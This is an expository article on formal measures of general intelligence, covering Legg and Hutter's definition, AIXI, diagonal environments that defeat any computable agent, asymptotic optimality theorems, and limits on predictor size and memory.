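# Measuring the general intelligence of finite agents: why none succeeds everywhere, and how they can be compared

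## Agents, environments, goals and the meanings of "general"

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is general to the extent that it achieves many goals in many environments. A program that can only play chess is narrow, while a person who can learn chess, cook a meal and find their way through a strange town is far more general. There are several arguments that no agent can succeed at everything. Some apply to any agent, some to any computer program, and some only to machines of limited size and speed. Every real agent therefore handles some situations better than others, and the practical problem is how to compare agents that succeed in different situations.

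The wording about goals and environments comes from Legg and Hutter's informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ..." They based it on the common features of some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, gathered in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007). In most of these, intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with an environment, has to do with success at some goal, and depends on how well the individual adapts to different goals and environments. Some earlier definitions in the collection had come close to Legg and Hutter's. D. Fogel in 1995 called a system intelligent if its adaptive behaviour meets goals in a range of environments, and P. Wang defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't include Wang's condition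 of limited resources, so an agent with unlimited memory and time qualifies as readily as a person does.

In 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote on a mailing list that there is a "general problem of intelligence", but that nobody can solve it without infinite computational resources; with finite resources, an agent will always achieve some complex goals better than others. Hutter keeps part of the exchange on his website as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Goertzel gave no proof, but pointed to mathematical work by Hutter and Schmidhuber, in particular to AIXI, an idealised agent of Hutter's that may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. Whether that work supports his claim depends on what "general" means.

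### The interaction loop

Legg and Hutter (2007) gave their informal definition a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence*. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The record of everything exchanged so far is the history. An agent, or policy, is a rule that chooses the next action from the history, and an environment is a rule that returns the next observation and reward. Either rule may be probabilistic.

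A taxi driver is an agent in this sense. Her actions are the turns she takes, her observations are what she sees of the road, and her environment is the town, including its traffic and passengers. A goal is a function that scores a history. The same drive may score very differently under the goal "reach the station" than under "use as little fuel as possible". A context is an environment together with a goal and the time allowed for reaching it, such as this town with the goal of reaching the station in twenty minutes. If the goal changes, or the time is cut to ten minutes, the context is different and the same driver may do much worse.

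Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. Someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will come up, 0, 1 or 2. A correct guess earns a dollar and a wrong one earns nothing. With fair coins, the best rule is to always guess 1, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, two heads come up in 81% of rounds and exactly one in 18%, so always guessing 1 does badly. An agent that keeps count of past tosses is general on a very small scale, because it can do well with both kinds of coin, though it makes some wrong guesses while it learns.

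In this set-up the goal is part of the environment, which determines when rewards come and therefore what is worth doing. In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) separates the two, with one probability distribution over goals and another over environments. The difference is mostly formal, since an environment can include a goal by giving the score as reward when the time is up. Legg and Hutter preferred a bare reward signal because it works for agents without language, much as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. They acknowledge the drawback that the agent must first discover what earns the reward. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent could not do the task or that it never found out what the task was.

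The description of a context should include the time allowed, because time can reverse a comparison between agents. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. They draw level at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Either a fixed deadline or discounting, which makes a reward count for less the further off it is, settles which agent did better. At a discount of 0.95 per step, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away counts as about 0.42. The time allowed also determines how much a score reflects what an agent can do immediately and how much it reflects what the agent can learn to do.

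### Computable and finite agents

A rule is computable if some program, given any history, produces the next action, or its probability, after finitely many steps. The definition puts no limit on how much memory or time the program uses. Even so, some well-defined rules are not computable. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So no program can reproduce the behaviour of an agent that goes left at step *n* if the *n*th program in some complete list eventually stops, and right if it runs forever, even though the agent's action at every step is fixed.

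Legg and Hutter let the agent be anything, including a rule of this kind or a person pressing buttons, but they require the environments to be computable. A computer could not be used to test an agent in an environment that no program describes, and most such environments would have little structure for an agent to learn. The requirement applies only to the environment's probabilities, so outcomes can still be random. An environment that tosses a fair coin qualifies because the probability of one half is computable, even though a typical infinite sequence of tosses is not.

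A finite agent is a computable agent with fixed limits on memory, time and energy. These limits rule out some programs that are not hard to write. Chess, for example, is a finite game, so a program could play it without mistakes by following every line of play to its end, but no machine has the time to run that program. A proof that no computable agent can do something also applies to every finite agent. An argument based on limited memory or time is narrower, because the same program might succeed on a bigger machine.

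All real agents, including people, are finite. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any real-world intelligence with limited resources will mix general principles with structures that reflect its particular tasks and environments. On this view, a finite agent needs some specialisation to work at all.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the reference machine

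Several proposals for comparing agents need a measure of how simple an environment is. The usual measure is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a few lines of code will print it. A long string of coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to its own length. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs that are more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. *K* is not computable. If a program could compute it, a slightly longer program could find and print a string whose complexity far exceeded that longer program's own length, which contradicts the definition of *K*. Any compressed version of an object still gives an upper bound on its complexity. For an environment, *K* is the length of the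 shortest program that describes how it behaves. Complexity is not the same as difficulty, since, as Legg and Hutter point out, a very intricate environment may give full reward whatever the agent does.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The reference machine is the universal computer, or programming language, used to measure that length. Changing the reference machine changes *K* by at most a constant, because a program in the old language still runs in the new one with an interpreter added, and the interpreter's length is the same for every object. The constant hardly matters for long strings, and Legg and Hutter describe *K* as nearly independent of the choice of machine. But it can matter a great deal for objects with short programs, since anyone can design a language in which some intricate environment has a very short program. Legg and Hutter's formula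 for intelligence halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity, so a shift of ten bits changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

### Three meanings of "maximally general"

In the strict sense, a maximally general agent is optimal in every context of a stated class. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call a policy optimal in an environment if, after every possible history, no other policy has a higher expected future reward. Under mild assumptions, each computable environment has an optimal policy, but no single policy is optimal in all of them. A construction that Leike and Hutter use shows this with just two environments. An agent faces two doors. In one environment, the left door leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and the right door leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In the other environment, the doors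 are swapped. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart before it chooses, and whichever door it takes, it does as badly as possible in one of them. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected reward is 0.5 in both environments, which is optimal in neither.

Another definition of maximal generality requires an agent to do at least as well as every rival in every context. This amounts to being optimal everywhere if the rivals include all possible agents, but the requirement is weaker if they include only programs of a certain size, because the best program of that size may still fall short of what is possible. The two-door example shows that no agent can meet even the weaker requirement. An agent that goes left does worse than one that goes right when heaven is on the right, and the reverse holds when heaven is on the left. Both agents are tiny programs, so limiting the size of the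 rivals does not exclude them.

Pareto optimality is a weaker standard. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) cautions that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because other agents start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth, though Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, even one that repeats a single action forever, is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so the property can't distinguish better policies from worse ones. If a rival beats a policy in some environment, the two must choose differently at some point. Another environment leads both to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the policy's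 action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it is not at least as good everywhere.

An agent can achieve the highest weighted average across environments, where the weights form a probability distribution that sets how much each environment counts. Suppose the environment with heaven on the left has a weight of 0.6 and the other has 0.4. Going left then averages 0.6, going right 0.4 and tossing a coin 0.5, so no agent can do better than one that goes left. Some agent also achieves the highest average in much larger classes of environments. To see why, suppose a lottery picks the environment once, at the start, with the weights as probabilities, and the agent is never told the result. The lottery and everything after it form a single environment, which has an optimal policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) relates this to Pareto optimality. A policy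 has the highest weighted average exactly when it is "balanced" Pareto optimal, which means that a rival's gains in some environments never outweigh, under the weighting, its losses in others. The best policy depends on the weights, and swapping the two weights in the example would make it best to go right.

AIXI is the optimal policy when the environment is drawn at random from all computable environments. It is not computable, and Leike and Hutter conclude that no computable policy achieves the highest average reward under any weighting that gives every such environment some weight. But a computable policy can get as close to that average as one likes. It can take its first *k* actions from a table that lists AIXI's action for each possible history, then act arbitrarily. If *k* is large enough, discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible. The table is finite, but with ten possible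 observation-and-reward pairs at each step, covering twenty actions takes more than 10¹⁹ entries.

Whether Goertzel's remark holds depends on what "generality" means. If it means being optimal everywhere, infinite resources do not help, because the two-door example applies to agents of any size. If it means achieving the highest average over all computable environments, no program can reach it, even with unlimited memory and time, though one can come arbitrarily close. The remark is most plausible for finite agents, whose limited memory and time force them to do some things less well than others.

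### Four agents in four contexts

A small example helps compare agents that are not maximally general in any sense. It has four contexts, A to D, whose weights add up to 1, and four agents whose scores lie between 0 and 1.

| Agent | A (weight 1/2) | B (weight 1/4) | C (weight 1/8) | D (weight 1/8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalist | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Weak all-rounder | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
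| Lopsided agent | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

It is not obvious which of them is the most general. The specialist resembles Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Legg and Hutter contrast Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, who would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. But the specialist in the table is perfect in the one context that counts for as much as the other three together, and it is unclear how far this should make up for its performance in those three.

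Comparing the agents context by context ranks only three of them. The generalist never does worse than the lopsided agent, which never does worse than the weak all-rounder. The specialist cannot be ranked against these three because it beats them all in A and loses to them all everywhere else. Even the ranking of the three is open to dispute if generality means an even spread of success. The weak all-rounder is as even as the generalist and more even than the lopsided agent. A measure of evenness alone would therefore rank it above the lopsided agent, which does at least as well in all four contexts and better in three.

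## Environments in which a given agent must fail

For any computable agent there is an environment in which it does as badly as possible at every step, although some other agent would do perfectly there. The environment runs the agent's own program on the history so far to predict its next action, then rewards only a different action. This is called the agent's diagonal environment, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of bits. Given any list of such sequences, written as a table with one sequence per row, the proof changes each bit on the diagonal to produce a sequence that differs from every row.

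### A sequence for every predictor

The argument is easiest to follow for predictors, which only guess the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, gave it in this form in 2006. It needs three premises:

1. The predictor is a program that answers 0 or 1, after finitely many steps, whatever finite string of bits it receives.
2. A longer program can contain the predictor, run it on the bits so far and write down the opposite of its guess.
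3. The sequence that this longer program writes is one of those on which the predictor is supposed to succeed.

The longer program runs the predictor on the empty string and outputs the opposite of its guess. It then runs the predictor on the bits output so far, outputs the opposite of the new guess, and repeats this step forever. The predictor always answers, so the sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit of it wrong. Legg counts a predictor as successful if it makes only finitely many mistakes, however much time, memory and data it uses. Even by this lenient standard, no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

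The sequence is also barely more complex than the predictor. The instruction to run a program and flip each bit it outputs has the same length whatever the program is, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence exceeds that of the predictor by at most a constant. A simple predictor must therefore fail on some simple sequence. Legg adds that the argument still holds if complexity also includes time or memory, because flipping one bit takes almost none of either.

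Suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last bit. Its first guess is 0, so the first bit of its diagonal sequence is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second bit is 0, and the sequence continues 101010…, a simple pattern. The opposite predictor, which also guesses 0 first but then always guesses that the bit will change, gets every bit of this sequence right except the first. But its own diagonal sequence is 111111…, on which the repeating predictor makes only one mistake.

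A better predictor could count the mistakes each rule makes and follow the rule with fewer, repeating the last bit when they are tied. It learns 101010… and 111111… equally well. Its diagonal sequence is 100110011…, in which the bits come in pairs after the first one. Its designer could add a rule for pairs, but the enlarged predictor would also have a diagonal sequence.

### Agents that act

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) construct an environment in which a given agent always fails. There are two actions, up and down. The reward is 0 if the action is the one the given agent would choose after the same history, and 1 otherwise. The given agent therefore receives 0 at every step, while an agent that always chose the other action would receive 1. If the given agent is computable, so is the environment.

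An agent cannot escape failure here by learning from feedback. The environment computes the agent's whole rule for choosing actions, including how it responds to failure, and rewards the action the agent doesn't choose. Suppose the agent starts with up and switches after every failure. It plays up, down, up, down, while the environment rewards down, up, down, up. Suppose instead that it chooses the action with the higher total reward so far, and goes up when the totals are equal. Neither action ever earns anything, so it goes up forever and never discovers that down would have been rewarded every time.

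Lattimore and Hutter use this environment to prove that no computable agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments (Theorem 8, part 2). An agent's shortfall at each step is the difference between the most discounted future reward that any agent could collect from that position and the amount it will collect itself. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall goes to zero. It may keep making serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a share of its time that shrinks to zero. In the diagonal environment, the shortfall is 1, the largest possible, at every step.

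### Putnam's universal learning machine

In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used the same idea against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, a programme for defining by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) reconstructs the argument. Putnam required that if the observations follow a computable pattern, an inductive method should, from some point on, always give the next observation in the pattern a probability above one half. He also required the method to be computable, in a slightly weaker sense than the usual one. But for any computable method, one can build a computable pattern by always choosing as the next observation an outcome to which the method does not give a probability above one half. The method then never meets the first requirement on that pattern. Putnam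 took this to rule out a "'cleverest possible' learning machine".

Carnap replied that he would consider only laws of finite span, in which each observation depends on a fixed number of those just before it. Putnam's own example was a law that singles out the prime-numbered positions in a sequence, and Carnap thought that no physicist would take such a law seriously. Putnam held that existing scientific methods could establish it, so an adequate account of those methods had to be able to establish it too. Carnap's restriction does not exclude every sequence on which a predictor fails. The repeating predictor still fails on 101010…, which obeys a law of finite span because each bit depends only on the one before.

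Putnam thought that scientists could satisfy both conditions by proposing hypotheses and relying on the earliest one that still fits the data. This method eventually settles on any true computable hypothesis if someone proposes it. Sterkenburg objects that Putnam was comparing a general scheme with a specific method. The scheme makes no predictions until something determines which hypotheses are proposed and in what order. If a program determines this, the whole procedure is computable and therefore has a diagonal sequence.

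Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin instead weakened the requirement of computability. A weighted mixture of all computable predictors converges on every computable pattern, but by Putnam's argument the mixture is not computable. Their theory uses a larger class of probability assignments, those that a program can approximate from below with estimates that only rise. This class does contain a member that covers all the others. But Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that a prediction is a ratio of two such probabilities, and a ratio can rise or fall when both its parts rise.

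Sterkenburg proves by a second diagonal argument that no program can approximate these predictions from below. If one could, another program could write 1s until the predicted probability of a further 1 passed one half, then write a 0, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence would be computable, but the predictions would never converge on it. The most a program can do is produce estimates that eventually settle, with no way to tell when they have. Anyone who uses it has to decide when to stop waiting, and if a program makes that decision, the resulting predictor is computable and fails somewhere. Sterkenburg adds that moving to higher levels of computability doesn't avoid the problem, because the same two diagonal arguments can be repeated there, and concludes that "there can be no universal prediction method".

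### Four objections

The most common complaint about diagonal environments is that they are contrived. Lattimore and Hutter partly agree. They write that the theorem would be a problem if the world were adversarial, but that in general it appears not to be. The exception they give is an environment that is also a learning agent, where each side may have to become ever more complex to keep up with the other. A card player who always bluffs in the same situations is in something like a diagonal environment once the opponents have noticed. A contrived construction can also produce an ordinary sequence. Someone could write down 101010…, for example, without having in mind the predictor that fails on it.

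The argument is limited because the environment must be able to compute the agent. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the construction generally fails for agents that are not computable, because the environment would not be computable either and would fall outside the class. It can also fail for a large agent if the class contains only environments much simpler than the agent. The environment does not need access to the agent, because the diagonal environment of every computable agent is itself a program in the class of all computable environments.

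Randomising gives an agent only limited help. Legg replies that a program can simulate a randomised predictor, estimate how likely it is to guess 1, and output whichever bit it is less likely to guess. The predictor is then right hardly more than half the time. The same method works against agents, and when there are ten actions, the least likely one has a probability of at most a tenth. Lattimore and Hutter left open whether a program with a source of random numbers could be weakly asymptotically optimal, though they thought this unlikely. Legg's construction is strong evidence against it. If a program can compute the agent's probabilities, an environment with two actions can hold the agent's expected reward to about one half at every step, while another agent earns 1.

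People could fail in the same way. A person's behaviour is also a rule that maps a history to an action, perhaps with some randomness, and asking a friend or changing one's mind is part of that rule. If a program could compute the probabilities of a person's actions, there is a diagonal environment in which that person fails. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that people are more general than machines. If human behaviour is not computable, the diagonal argument does not apply, but other limits hold for agents of every kind.

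### One choice that cannot be undone

The two mirror-image environments with doors to heaven and hell give such a limit, because the first action decides all later reward. An agent that goes left with probability 0.7 scores 0.7 on average if heaven is on the left and 0.3 if it is on the right. Any agent's two scores add up to 1, so it cannot score above 0.5 in both. With a hundred doors and heaven behind only one, there are a hundred environments, and every agent averages exactly 0.01 across them. These environments are the same for every agent, so none of them needs to compute anything about the agent.

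The difficulty comes from the trap, a low-reward state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could leave hell and take the other door, a wrong choice corrected at once would lose it only the first reward, which is 5% of the total at a discount of 0.95 per step. It would still score 0.95, and its two scores would add up to 1.95.

Since no agent can avoid every trap, Lattimore and Hutter judge an agent against what is still achievable from wherever it has ended up. This standard is generous, because an agent in hell gets no reward but still counts as optimal, since no other agent could get any in its place. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this and consider it unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

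### When exploration has to stop

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall, and not just its average shortfall, goes to zero. Lattimore and Hutter prove (Theorem 8, part 1) that no deterministic policy, computable or not, meets even this forgiving standard in all computable environments.

The proof starts with an environment where up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives none. With a discount of 0.95, an agent that is about to go down six times in a row can expect at most 0.37, instead of the 0.5 it would get by going up. If such runs kept recurring, its shortfall would never settle at zero. A strongly optimal agent must therefore reach some step *T* after which it never goes down six times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, after *T*, the sixth consecutive down and every down that directly follows it give a reward of 1. The agent never sees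 this difference, so it behaves as before and still gets at most 0.5, while going down from then on would be worth about 0.77. The second environment depends on the agent only through the number *T*, so it is computable even when the agent is not.

Part 3 concerns agents that become more far-sighted with age, as Lattimore and Hutter think people generally do. The reward at step *k* has a weight of 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)), so at step 100, half of the remaining weight falls on the next 100 steps, and at step 1,000, half falls on the next 1,000. The environment can place its best reward after a run of down moves as long as the agent's life so far. An agent that kept making such runs would spend too large a share of its life on them, but if it stops, it misses the reward. Under this discounting, no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal.

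With geometric discounting, where every step reduces the weight by the same factor, the agent looks no further ahead as it ages, and short bursts of exploration are enough. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent that acts as if it were in the first listed environment that fits everything it has seen. At step *t*, with probability 1/*t*, it starts a burst of random actions lasting about log *t* steps. Over the first million steps it starts about 14 bursts, which take up roughly a hundred steps in total. The agent is not computable, partly because no program can find the first computable environment that fits the history.

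### How Inq gets round the theorem

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) summarises the 2011 theorem as showing that no agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least under geometric discounting. Yet *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal with probability 1 in all computable environments, including those with random outcomes. The results are compatible because they make different assumptions.

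In Lattimore and Hutter's paper, a policy gives one action for each history. In a deterministic environment this fixes everything the agent will ever do, so there is a fixed step *T* after which it never makes the long run. Inq, however, chooses some of its actions at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/*t* at step *t* becomes ever less likely to explore, but it still explores infinitely often. No environment can then be designed around a step after which exploration has ended.

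Random exploration is not enough by itself. If an agent committed to six poor moves at a time, its expected future reward would drop whenever it began such a sequence, and the strong standard does not allow these drops to continue indefinitely. Inq instead decides at every step whether to continue exploring. It keeps a weight for each possible environment and, for each length of exploration, computes the plan expected to change those weights most. Its probability of following a plan is proportional to the plan's expected information gain, up to a limit that is lower for longer plans. Inq's initial weights leave only a finite amount of information to gain, so its probability of exploring falls to zero, but not while there is still something useful to learn.

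The proof also assumes a bounded horizon, meaning the agent does not become more and more far-sighted. This rules out the discounting in part 3. Inq is not computable either, since its initial weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity.

| Result | Policies covered | Discounting | Standard | Does such an agent exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter, part 1 | Deterministic, computable or not | Any computable | Strong | No |
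| Lattimore and Hutter, part 2 | Deterministic and computable | Any computable | Weak | No |
| Lattimore and Hutter, part 3 | Deterministic, computable or not | Horizon grows with age | Weak | No |
| Lattimore and Hutter, agent with bursts | Random exploration, not computable | Geometric | Weak | Yes, in deterministic environments |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019), Inq | Random exploration, not computable | Bounded horizon | Strong | Yes |

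The two-door problem also applies to Inq. Its scores on that problem still add up to 1, and if it takes the wrong door, it counts as optimal once it is in hell.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI, which achieves the highest weighted average over computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal. Hutter had conjectured that it met the weak standard, but, as Lattimore and Hutter report, Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed initial weighting does. His proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

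Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show why with a much simpler Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the second action never giving a reward, and 1/4 to it giving one from the start. At a discount of 0.9, trying the second action once at the beginning is worth about 0.59 on average, which is better than a steady 0.5. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it then assigns a probability of 102/103 to the action never giving a reward. Another try is worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes the first action forever, even if the second starts to give a reward at step 1,000.

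The agent is right to stop, given how it weights environments. It fails in those where the action's reward comes late, but it gives these environments very little weight, and checking for them would lose more than it is expected to gain. Achieving the highest weighted average is therefore a different aim from behaving optimally in every environment, and an agent may have to give up one to achieve the other.

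### What happens to agents that keep exploring

Cohen and colleagues also prove that continued exploration is dangerous, assuming that the true environment offers no way to stay close to the maximum reward forever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. Applied to the agent's own destruction, this means that the agent is either destroyed or "incapacitated", which means it can no longer bring about its own destruction. A person or an autopilot that lost this ability would also lose many others.

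The proof relies on the fact that an agent that must do well in every computable environment has to try everything. Suppose the agent has followed some plan a thousand times with poor results. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward forever if it follows the plan once more. The agent cannot ignore this possibility, so it follows every computable plan infinitely often, provided that the situation in which the plan starts keeps recurring. If one of these plans has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and this chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

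Under the slightly weaker theorem for weakly optimal agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible. Neither theorem establishes how long this takes, so an agent could do useful work for a very long time first. The theorems also don't apply to AIXI, and Cohen and colleagues say that its decision to stop exploring seems reasonable given their result.

One proposed agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. With a bounded horizon, Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and relies on the mentor less and less. In a test in a small environment with traps, it outperformed both a weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents. This approach gives up the goal of behaving optimally in every environment, and it is only as safe as the mentor's exploration.

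### How much of the class is out of reach

The impossibility results depend on a very wide class of environments. Sunehag and Hutter show that for any finite list of deterministic environments, there is an agent that eventually acts optimally in all of them, where acting optimally means getting the most reward still available from its current position. The agent assumes it is in the environment on the list where it could get the most reward, and acts on that assumption until something contradicts it. It then removes that environment and picks again, so it can be wrong at most as many times as there are environments on the list. For 100 environments and a discount factor of 0.95, their bound implies that the agent falls short by more than 5% of the maximum in at most about 6,000 steps over its lifetime. If the environments are computable, so is the agent. Like any other computable agent, it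 has a diagonal environment in which it fails, but that environment is not on the list.

Lattimore and Hutter note that a program with a source of random numbers can also run their agent with bursts for an infinite class of environments, if another program can list them all. One such class contains all environments with finitely many states, deterministic changes of state and rational rewards. But any program that lists all the computable environments also lists some programs that get stuck.

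The diagonal argument takes a given agent and constructs an environment in which it fails. That environment does not defeat every agent, since Legg proves that every computable sequence has a predictor that gets it completely right and is hardly more complex than the sequence itself. The argument also does not show that an agent fails in most environments. A predictor keeps failing on infinitely many computable sequences, since one can fill the odd-numbered places with any computable pattern and use the even-numbered places to contradict the predictor. But there are infinitely many computable sequences in total, so we need a weighting to say what share of them the predictor fails on.

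How much the guaranteed failure matters also depends on the agent. The predictor that repeats the last bit fails on a sequence that any reasonable test would include. But if a predictor's shortest program is a billion bits long, the lemma guarantees only that it fails on some sequence, which may itself take about a billion bits to describe. Such a predictor could still succeed on every sequence that anyone is likely to give it.

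## How large and costly a widely capable agent must be

A predictor's size also limits how wide a class of sequences it can cover completely. Legg found that the shortest program that succeeds on every computable sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most *n* bits is itself about *n* bits long, where success again means making only finitely many mistakes. He gives the predictor unlimited memory, time and data, so the result concerns only the length of its program.

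### A predictor for every sequence of up to n bits

A sequence belongs to this class if some program of at most *n* bits writes it. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such programs, so a predictor could run them all and predict the next bit from one whose output matches the bits so far. But some programs write a few bits and then nothing more, and no general test can identify them, so a predictor that waited for every program would wait forever.

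Legg solves this by building into the predictor one number, *h*, which is how many of the programs write an infinite sequence (Lemma 4.2). After seeing *k* bits, the predictor runs all the programs in parallel until *h* of them have each written *k* + 1 bits, which must happen eventually. It then finds an output that begins with the *k* bits it has seen and predicts that output's next bit. If several outputs match the *k* bits, it follows the program that comes first in alphabetical order.

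Suppose there are only four programs. One writes 0000…, another writes 0101…, a third writes 011 and stops, and the fourth writes nothing. Two of them write forever, so *h* is 2. The true sequence is 0101…. After 01, the predictor waits for two outputs of three symbols. If 000 and 011 arrive first, it predicts 1 and is wrong. After 010, it waits for two outputs of four symbols, which only the two infinite programs can supply, and from then on it makes no mistakes. With any number of programs, the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, because the outputs of programs that stop are eventually too short and the wrong infinite sequences eventually differ from the true one.

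Since *h* is less than 2ⁿ⁺¹, the predictor can store it in about *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits. The logarithmic term counts the bits used to mark where the number ends. For *n* = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a constant for the instructions.

A predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity at most *n* cannot be much shorter than *n* bits (Theorem 4.3). Every predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence, so this predictor's diagonal sequence must have complexity above *n*. That sequence is more complex than the predictor by at most a constant *c*, so the predictor's complexity must be above *n* − *c*.

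This bound applies to the class as a whole. A short predictor can still succeed on some very complex sequences (Lemma 3.2). For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 succeeds on any sequence made of a million random bits followed by zeros forever, because it makes only finitely many mistakes, about half a million. A slightly longer predictor can learn any finite string that repeats forever, however complex the string is.

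Legg extends the result to agents that act, because they must predict which actions will bring rewards. In the simplest case, the environment rewards the agent for guessing the next bit of a sequence. An agent that eventually guesses correctly in all such environments of up to *n* bits contains a predictor for all of their sequences, so it also needs about *n* bits.

### Which sequences require a long program

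Legg also constructs a short, fixed predictor that succeeds on every sequence generated by a program that, from some point on, writes the *n*th bit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps (Lemma 6.2). After seeing *n* bits, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then predicts the next bit using the first program, in alphabetical order, whose output matches the bits seen so far. It does not need *h*, because the time limit determines when it stops waiting for a program's output. The proof also works with faster-growing limits.

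So only sequences that are practically impossible to compute require a long predictor. An agent that never encounters such a sequence can have a short program, but it may need enormous computing time. After 100 bits, the short predictor makes a single prediction by running about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, roughly 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in total. The short predictor's own diagonal sequence has a short description, but no program generates it fast enough for the predictor to learn it.

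### How far the Gödel argument reaches

Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, provided that a program can list the axioms. Legg derives a similar result for predictors (Theorem 7.1). Any consistent formal system that can express the statement "this predictor succeeds on every sequence of up to *n* bits" cannot prove any such statement once *n* passes some threshold, although infinitely many of them are true.

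To see why, imagine a program that searches through all proofs until it finds one for a given *n*, then prints the predictor it describes. The program contains the axioms, some fixed code and the number *n*, which takes roughly log *n* bits. The predictor's complexity is therefore at most a constant plus about log *n*, but Theorem 4.3 requires it to be nearly *n*. These bounds contradict each other for large *n*, so no such proof exists. Legg puts the threshold on the order of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine.

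Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful learning agents. His theorem supports a narrower conclusion, because it rules out only proofs that cover every sequence of up to *n* bits, including those that nobody could compute in practice. Lemma 6.2 proves that a short predictor succeeds on all sequences that are not extremely slow to compute. Mathematicians can also prove that the construction in Lemma 4.2 works for every *n*, given the right value of *h*, but above the threshold they cannot prove which value is right. Someone could still build such a predictor by luck, though no finite test could confirm that it had made its last mistake.

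### What a fixed memory can hold

Suppose an environment shows an agent *b* random bits, waits, and then rewards it for repeating them. There are 2ᵇ possible strings. If the agent is a machine with fewer than 2ᵇ states, at least two strings leave it in the same state, so it cannot reliably recall both. A machine with 1,000 states can recall at most 1,000 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, so its success rate is at most 97.7%. With 20 bits, the limit falls below 0.1%. Random guessing does not raise either limit.

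Every machine of that size fails in this environment, even though the environment, unlike a diagonal one, contains no information about the agent. A larger machine can pass the test easily. The designer of a 1,000-state machine can choose which 24 strings it will get wrong, so two machines of the same size can each do better than the other on some strings. This is a small, provable case of Goertzel's remark that a finite agent does better at some things than at others.

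Goertzel and Monroe expect the same of any physical system, because quantum theory and special relativity limit how much information can be processed with a given amount of space, time and energy. They call a totally general intelligence "a fiction", though perhaps a useful one in mathematics. Physical limits guarantee that some tasks are too large for any given system, but they give no reason to think anyone needs those tasks done.

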